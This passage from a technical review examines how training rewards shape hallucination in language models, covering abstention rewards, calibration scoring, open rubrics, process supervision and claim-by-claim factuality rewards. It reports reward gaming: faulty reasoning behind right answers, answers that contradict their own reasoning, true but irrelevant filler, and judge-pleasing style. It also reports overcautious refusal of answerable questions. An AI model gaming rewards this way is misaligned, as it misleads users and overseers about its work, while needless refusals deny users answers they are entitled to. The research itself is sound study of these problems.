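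The 99% refusal rate on factual questions is hard to interpret because all five of the researchers' tests with answerable questions were in mathematics or physics. The model may also have started to refuse factual questions that it could have answered. Unanswerable problems also differ from unknown facts, because a careful reader can see that a problem is missing a number but can't tell from a question about a birthday whether the model has learned the date.

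Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, isolated the effect of the reward by keeping the questions, the model and the training method the same. They used GRPO to train two open models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. In one version, a right answer earned +1 and everything else −1. In the other, abstaining earned 0 instead. (Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, marks of +1 and −1 have the same effect as marks of 1 and 0.)

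The table gives averages over CRAG and three other factual tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without documents* | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
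| Abstaining earns more than a wrong answer | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| *With documents* | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining earns more than a wrong answer | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Since only the reward differed, this is strong evidence that right-or-wrong rewards teach models of this size to stop abstaining. Whether they then make more false statements depends on how many more questions they learn to answer correctly. Without documents, Llama had abstained on 15 of every 100 questions. After it stopped abstaining, it gave about 5 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100. With documents, it also stopped abstaining, but its accuracy rose so much that it gave fewer wrong answers. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave more wrong answers in both settings.

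*KARL* (2026), which proposes another reward for abstaining, cites earlier studies and treats it as established that training on checkable final answers generally tends to make models abstain less. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models do not always guess. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 2.6% for o4-mini. The comparison does not show which part of training caused the difference.

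### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above this threshold and abstaining when it is below.

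| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance | Expected score of a blind birthday guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

A small penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from inventing dates at random while still rewarding it for half-informed guesses. A birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a negative expected score once the penalty L exceeds 1/364. For an answer with a 30% chance, L must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43.

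Giving credit for abstentions has the same effect as penalising errors. If wrong answers score zero but abstaining scores t = L/(1 + L) points, the threshold is again t. With a credit of 0.75, for example, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than misstating how many people an elevator can hold. The net score in AA-Omniscience applies the same penalty of 1 to both kinds of error.

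The rule also assumes that a model can tell how likely it is to be right. Training does not automatically teach this, since a model can earn rewards by learning the answers to its training questions. To judge its answers to new questions, it has to learn which signs go with being wrong. Wei and colleagues found some evidence that models can learn this, using a set of hard questions that almost none of their models answered correctly. The model that earned more for abstaining than for a wrong answer abstained on 84.5% of them and was wrong on the other 15.5%. The model whose training answers were marked only right or wrong was wrong on nearly all of them.

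### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping right answers at +1 and wrong answers at −1. If the reward for abstaining is *a* and an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, that is, when *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with retrieved documents.

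| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it again to +0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers, along with 6.1 right ones.

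Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong answers, which is the same trade-off that a reward of 0 makes. If each wrong answer counted three times as much as a right one, the model trained with +0.5 would score highest. The experiment is better evidence that developers can adjust how often a model abstains than that any one reward is best.

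*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of control across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training the models on example abstentions first sometimes helped them recognise when to abstain. This fits with GRPO, which can only reinforce abstentions that the model already produces.

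Fine-tuning a model on example abstentions can also make it abstain on problems it could previously solve. In one comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to every training question that it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, it then abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct factual answers also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, to 16.3%, so the abstentions were not the only cause. The model trained with GRPO and a reward of 0 for abstaining solved 84.6%.

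A more elaborate approach teaches the model to check an answer before giving it. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to question their own answers to factual questions, and reports large reductions in hallucination with a minor loss of correct responses. The example checks used for training may contain invented facts, so the method is designed to teach the model how to check without teaching it those facts.

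### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another option is to let the model answer every question but also require a probability that its answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both the answer and the probability:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to judge probabilities. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence receives a reward of −0.81, while the same answer stated with 10% confidence receives −0.01.

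If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.40.

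Some ways of scoring confidence can favor wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − ln 2 on average, or about −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward avoids this problem if the penalty for misplaced confidence has a suitable upper limit, as the Brier score does.

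The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
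|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for answer and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration errors after right-or-wrong training are almost exactly the model's error rates, 37.0% and 46.1%. A model that claimed complete certainty about every answer would get the same figures. Part of the reason may be that this model had to state its confidence only in the test, never during training.

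Rewarding confidence lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other tests. A second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right did almost as well, with calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but using it means running two models.

Accuracy fell more in one version of the experiment on mathematics, in which Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by DeepSeek-R1. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, perhaps because the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

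The well-calibrated model in the last row of the table still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. If asked for an unknown birthday, it would maximize its reward by naming a date and stating a confidence of about 0.3%. The stated confidence becomes useful if someone acts on it, for example by having the software hide answers with a confidence below 75%. Kalai and colleagues warn that some users ignore such numbers.

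### Stating the marking rule in the question

If a test penalises wrong answers but the prompt does not state the penalty, a model cannot reliably match its caution to it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the marking rule in the prompt. They note that some examinations for people already have announced penalties for wrong answers, such as India's engineering and medical entrance examinations, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

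A model can then adapt to each rule, guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which testers can measure from right and wrong answers without asking the model for a probability. They propose adding such rules to the main benchmarks because developers could easily overlook a separate hallucination test.

To see how this would affect developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy for hallucination on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table gives scores per 100 questions without and with the remedy. The penalty applies to wrong answers.

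| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With no penalty and no stated rule, the score is accuracy, and the remedy lowered it for all four models. But the number of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) also fell, from 28 to 9 per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44 to 14 for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a remedy that removed about two thirds of these models' wrong answers.

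When the prompt included the rule, the remedy raised every score, including plain accuracy. But the gain in accuracy came from a different procedure. When there was no penalty for errors, the prompt included an instruction never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. With a penalty of 1, the remedy raised the scores whether or not the prompt included the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to favour the remedy.

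Stating the rule changed how the models behaved. With a penalty of 1 and no remedy, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it had been withholding some correct answers.

A similar instruction changed GPT-5-mini even more. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It had initially scored below o4-mini because it declined to answer more often, not because it had less knowledge.

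Without the remedy, the models were not cautious enough when penalties were high, even though the prompt stated the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the table scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues have several reservations about their proposal. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that leaves this unstated is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model recognises which errors are serious, although it is difficult to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of harm. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

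The four models ran on their default settings without any adjustment for cost, so the experiment was also not a controlled comparison between them. It tested whether a scoring rule would favour one remedy, not whether developers would adopt it or whether training under stated rules would make models hallucinate less.

### Low hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis reports a 4% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience. Rewards for abstaining could explain this rate, but so could other methods.

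A model does not need much knowledge to get a low rate either. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis standings, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The benchmark's instruction to answer only when confident may also lower the rates. A model that follows that instruction well may still guess when a user asks the same question without it.

Some developers have adopted measures that penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score like the one in AA-Omniscience, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer. Neither shows which rewards the companies used in training.

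## Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

Process supervision can lower a model's reward for a false step even when its answer is right. In chess and arithmetic, where a program can check each step, this training has made models' reasoning much more accurate without making their answers worse. Facts about the world are harder to check, because a grader needs an outside source to tell whether a date or a name is right. Rewarding individual factual claims can also teach a model to say less, or to pad its answers with true but irrelevant statements.

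### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

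For outcome supervision, the model went through several rounds of generating 96 solutions to each training problem and training on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because the model trains on every written step, not only the answer. In the test, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

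| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, and outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of labelling per problem instead of a full written solution. But the model trained on final answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model gave the right answer, 12, but its reasoning included the line that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

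The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure with a majority vote would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model trained on written solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

Outcome supervision can also teach a reward model to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome reward model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its predictions matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time and the outcomes themselves only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. When they trained the language model on this reward model's scores instead of directly on final answers, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to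 a right answer.

Reward models also helped the system decide when to abstain. When it declined to answer the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions had the lowest process reward scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, a fivefold reduction. The same rule reduced errors only threefold for the model trained on final answers.

### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more labels. Their raters marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but scored highly under the current reward model, because solutions with obvious mistakes would have improved the model little.

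Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train the process reward model that picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. An outcome reward model did so for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome reward model had about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of human raters. Labels for each step gave better results than labels for whole solutions, whatever the amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model also gave better results than a check of the final answer, which accepts a right answer even when the reasoning is faulty.

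The process reward model's advantage also carried over to new subjects. On 234 questions from recent tests in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

### Checked claims in chess

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used step rewards to train the generator. They chose chess because the program Stockfish plays far better than any person and can supply a reference value for almost any claim about a position. They first fine-tuned open models with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 artificial analyses. Each analysis considers three moves and states what each captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win.

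They then continued with GRPO on positions from 50,000 puzzles. In one version, the reward depended on the final move alone, with a small chess network estimating the chance of winning after it. In the other, the model also earned a reward for the claims in its analysis. A claimed chance of winning gets full marks within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none if it is more than 10 points away. If the model claims 82% and Stockfish gives 87%, the mark is

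1 − (5 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) ≈ 0.51

A missing claim scores zero. During training, weight in the reward shifts towards the marks for the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

| Qwen3-8B | After fine-tuning | Reward for the move | Reward for the move and the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in the chance of winning | 31 points | 45 points | 22 points |
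| Predicted play that matches Stockfish's | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Captures described correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Checks identified correctly | 65.1% | 93.6% | 98.8% |
| Chosen move is the one its analysis rates highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

Rewarding the model only for its moves made it two and a half times as likely to find the best move, but made most of its analysis worse. In more than a quarter of positions, it recommended a different move from the one that was best according to its own analysis. The average number of moves it compared also fell from 2.2 to 1.6. Rewarding the claims in its analysis as well kept the gain in accuracy and reversed the decline in the analysis.

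The effect was larger in the second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its choice of move agreed with its analysis in 97.8% of positions after fine-tuning, 31.2% after training that rewarded only the moves, and 98.5% after training that also rewarded the claims.

Some of the measured damage may come from missing claims rather than false ones. Kim and colleagues count a missing estimate of the chance of winning as an error of 100 points, so a model that stops giving estimates is scored as very inaccurate even if it says nothing false. But training on moves alone also made Qwen3-8B much better at identifying checks.

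### A language model as the judge of reasoning

Few subjects have an equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to check the reasoning, so developers may be tempted to use another language model instead. Kim and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, which rated each analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. They then had two other models rate the results on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reward during training | Rating by GPT-4o | Rating by Gemini 3 Flash |
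|---|---|---|
| The move only, without fine-tuning first | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| The move and GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| The move and checked claims | 3.42 | 3.50 |

Rewarding the reasoning with the judge's ratings worked no better than not rewarding it, and by GPT-4o's count it worked worse. The model trained on these ratings often wrote as if thinking aloud. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini scored this style as careful reasoning, whether or not the claims were correct. Using the judge also added about 25% to the training time, while checking claims added about 3% because the researchers had already run Stockfish on all the positions.

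This result comes from one small judge with a general list of criteria, and a stronger judge that checked for factual errors might do better. The final ratings also come from language models, although one human annotator's scores for 50 analyses agreed well with those of a third judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

### The same pattern in arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K, where a program can check each calculation and whether the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning.

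| Qwen3-0.6B | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Reward for the answer | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Reward for the answer and the steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Training on answers alone barely changed the share of correct calculations, but the share of final answers that differed from the reasoning's conclusion rose from 18% to 38%. Reading the reasoning therefore became a less reliable way to check the final answer.

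### Whether outcomes can teach sound steps

The theorem by Jia and colleagues, that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision if the data has good coverage, seems to conflict with these results. The conflict mostly disappears once one looks at what they mean by an outcome. In their setting, every step h of a response has a true reward r*ₕ, and the outcome is the sum:

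R = r*₁ + r*₂ + … + r*_H

The learner sees only R. It looks for a rule that assigns rewards to steps so that their sums match the observed totals. Jia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting error in the estimated average reward of any new model is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Number of steps in a response |
| N | Number of responses in the data |
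| M | Number of candidate rules for assigning rewards |
| δ | Probability that the bound fails |
| C | Coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contains it |

More data shrinks the error, and longer responses increase it only moderately. If C stays the same, quadrupling the number of responses halves the bound.

In the earlier question of whether Australia's capital is east of Perth, a grader that reported how many of the three steps were true would give 3 to a response that named Canberra and 2 to one that named Sydney. From enough varied responses, a learner could work out that "Sydney" had lost the point. A grader that checks only the final answer gives both responses 1, so a learner couldn't identify the false step from these marks, however many it had. The theorem therefore shows that a total can replace separate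 marks for each step when the total includes those marks, but a check of the final answer usually doesn't include them.

The coverage condition is also hard to meet for language models. Many chess games pass through the same position, so data from one player can be used to learn about another. For a language model, the situation at each token is all the text so far, which almost never repeats. In their analysis of a related method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole responses, which can become exponentially harder as responses get longer.

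Their main result concerns learning from a fixed set of data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead studies models that explore for themselves, and identifies a problem that is easy to learn with a reward for each step but hard to learn with a reward only at the end.

### Judges that learn to check steps

Outcome supervision can still teach a model that judges solutions to check their steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* has a model read a problem and a proposed solution, write out its thoughts, mark each step as valid or not, and then predict whether the solution is right. The reward depends only on the prediction. But GRPO reinforces every token of a successful response, so if careful checking leads to better predictions, the model learns to check carefully.

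The researchers trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on 3,200 solutions without step labels. Its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 with prompting alone, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9.

A lower bound on how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about the steps helps explain when this works:

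information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the outcome D before it writes anything, given its first reading R. The second grows with the share of wrong predictions, Pₑ, while this share is below one half. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were valid, Y. In mathematics the third term is small, because valid steps nearly always lead to the right answer. If a task can succeed despite bad steps, the term is large and the bound guarantees little.

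Tests on models that use tools fit this explanation. The researchers trained three judges and measured how often each found the first mistake in a series of actions. On tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the judges improved by 2.4, 7.6 and 17.2 points. On questions from HotpotQA, two improved by 0.8 points and the third got worse by 3.2. The judges improved least on HotpotQA, which is also the closest of the four kinds of task to ordinary factual questions.

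This is consistent with the results in chess. A judge earns its reward by correctly assessing a solution it did not write, and finding the mistakes helps it do that. A model that writes its own solution earns its reward for the answer, which it may reach without sound steps.

### Valid steps from a false premise

Suppose someone asks a model how many years after discovering penicillin Alexander Fleming won the Nobel Prize. He discovered it in 1928 and won the prize in 1945, so the answer is 17. The model reasons as follows:

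| Step | True? | Follows from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1930 | No | Nothing earlier bears on it |
| He won the Nobel Prize in 1945 | Yes | Nothing earlier bears on it |
| 1945 − 1930 = 15, so he won it 15 years later | Only the subtraction | Yes |

A program that checks arithmetic would find no errors in this response. Uesato and colleagues' raters would have labelled the first step and every later step wrong, because they counted a step as correct only if everything up to that point was correct. Lightman and colleagues' raters would have stopped after the first step. A grader who checks only whether each step follows from the ones before it would pass the last step, although its conclusion is false.

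Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built arguments of this kind by inserting one unsupported step into each correct chain of formal logic and recalculating everything after it to follow from the error. They tested several models on 100 of these arguments, each 7 to 10 steps long. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the arguments. GPT-5's figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Part of the gap is expected, since a model that wrongly rejects any earlier step has already missed the first real error.

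A logic puzzle contains all the facts a grader needs to check each step. To apply process supervision to a statement such as the year of Fleming's discovery, the grader needs outside evidence, because more careful reasoning would not correct a wrong year. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and uses another language model to decide whether a set of evidence supports each one. It then adds these marks to the reward for the final answer. With a reliable source on Fleming, this method would penalise the first sentence about him directly, whereas an answer-only reward would penalise it only because the final total is wrong.

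Rewarding individual steps can still give credit to the wrong words. *FARCA* (2026) points out that a single reasoning step can contain both true and false claims, which all receive the same score if training scores the step as a whole. The checks are also uncertain, so the method accounts for their reliability when it assigns credit.

### Marking an answer claim by claim

A model's biography of a person may contain 40 claims, some true and some false, with no single final answer to check. Marking each claim separately resembles process supervision, although the claims need not be steps toward a conclusion. Whether it works like process supervision depends on whether training applies each mark to the words of that claim or combines the marks into one reward for the whole response.

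Early work combined the marks to compare whole responses. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Here, the better response was the one with fewer errors. Suppose it has nine true sentences and one false one, while the worse response has five of each. DPO then favours the false sentence in the better response over the five true ones in the worse.

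*Mask-DPO* (2025) leaves those six sentences out, so the model learns only from the true sentences of the better response and the false sentences of the worse one.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, so the model trained on responses it had just written. They were partly responding to the lower factual accuracy of reasoning models. On six tests with long answers, web searches supported 44.7% of the claims by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a reasoning trace. The difference was similar for QwQ-32B, at 38.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B, at 51.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' training on mathematics and programming included too little work on factual accuracy, though the comparison does not isolate that cause.

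Their grader, a faster version of a tool called VeriScore, has one language model extract the checkable claims from a response, searches Google for each, and has a model decide whether the results support it. If F of T claims have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference response, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Training gives the whole response this one reward, so it assigns credit as outcome supervision does, even though the claims are checked one by one.

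With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1%. The number of supported claims per response also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o picked the new answer over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons.

### Saying less and saying more

If the reward were only the share of claims that are true, a model would score highest by making only one claim that was almost certain to be true. The table compares three possible answers and omits the relevance term.

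| Answer | F/T | F/(T + 1) | With λ = 0.01 | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, which is true | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 claims, 9 of them true | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 50 claims, 40 of them true | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

Ranking by the simple share puts the shortest answer first. Adding 1 to the number of claims, which Chen and colleagues did to avoid dividing by zero, is enough to put it last. With a weight of 0.1 on detail, the longest answer ranks first, although it contains ten false claims. No choice of weights is neutral, because each determines how many true claims offset a false one.

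The incentive to say less appeared in an early stage of Chen and colleagues' own training. Before using GRPO, they generated ten responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest share of supported claims. The share rose by 11 percentage points, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

In the GRPO stage, the main problem was irrelevance. Chen and colleagues tried several versions of the reward:

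| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

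The model with the highest supported share gave the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. It had learned to add general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, gave no details of his work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. This answer would score highly if only factual accuracy counted.

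Rewarding relevance reduced the problem in these tests, but later evidence suggests that it does not eliminate the problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that in FactGRPO, a reward of this type, the relevance term contributed little, so the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that gave long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained such filler.

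*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages filler and guesses by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each claim. If a true claim adds 1 to the reward and every claim subtracts ε, making a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected reward only if p is greater than ε. A penalty for wrong answers creates the same kind of threshold, but here it applies to every claim in a response. The method also applies the reward only to the tokens of the claims, so that it does not affect the confidence the model states for each one. However, a true but irrelevant claim still receives a net reward of 1 − ε.

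A penalty per claim also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) observes that the usual checks score what a model says, not what a full answer should contain. It proposes listing the information that a good answer to each question needs and rewarding the model for covering it. If the list for a biography had ten items, a single true sentence about the person's job would cover one of them.

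*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage, but bases its checklist on verified facts that the base model can already express. A separate reward model scores the truth of the claims, which avoids searching the web during training. Limiting the checklist to the model's existing knowledge also avoids rewarding it for guessing facts it never learned.

Kim and colleagues had an easier version of this problem. Their format fixed in advance which claims a chess analysis should make, so every omission lowered the model's score, and Stockfish supplied the correct values. For open questions, someone has to decide what the answer should include as well as what is true.

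The measured gains in factual accuracy also rest on automatic checks. No people checked the results, and Chen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that human checking costs $4 per response. They used different language models for training and for the final tests, but both followed the VeriScore procedure, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write claims that this procedure accepts.

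## Whether supervision adds knowledge or draws out what is there

Language models have learned more correct answers than they usually give. Their internal computations also distinguish many true statements from false ones, but models learn these distinctions from their training text, and the distinctions are least reliable where that text is misleading. Training on example answers or rewards mostly changes how readily a model gives answers it has already learned. It can also add facts, though rewards do this far less efficiently than text.

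### Storing, recognising and stating a fact

A fact is recoverable if some prompt, hint or number of attempts gets the model to produce it. A model separates true from false internally if a simple program can distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the next token. Both conditions can hold for a fact and the model can still answer a question about it incorrectly.

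In one example from *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. They scored possible answers in several ways. One score is the model's probability of generating the answer. Another, P(True), is the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A third comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates whether the answer is right.

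| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

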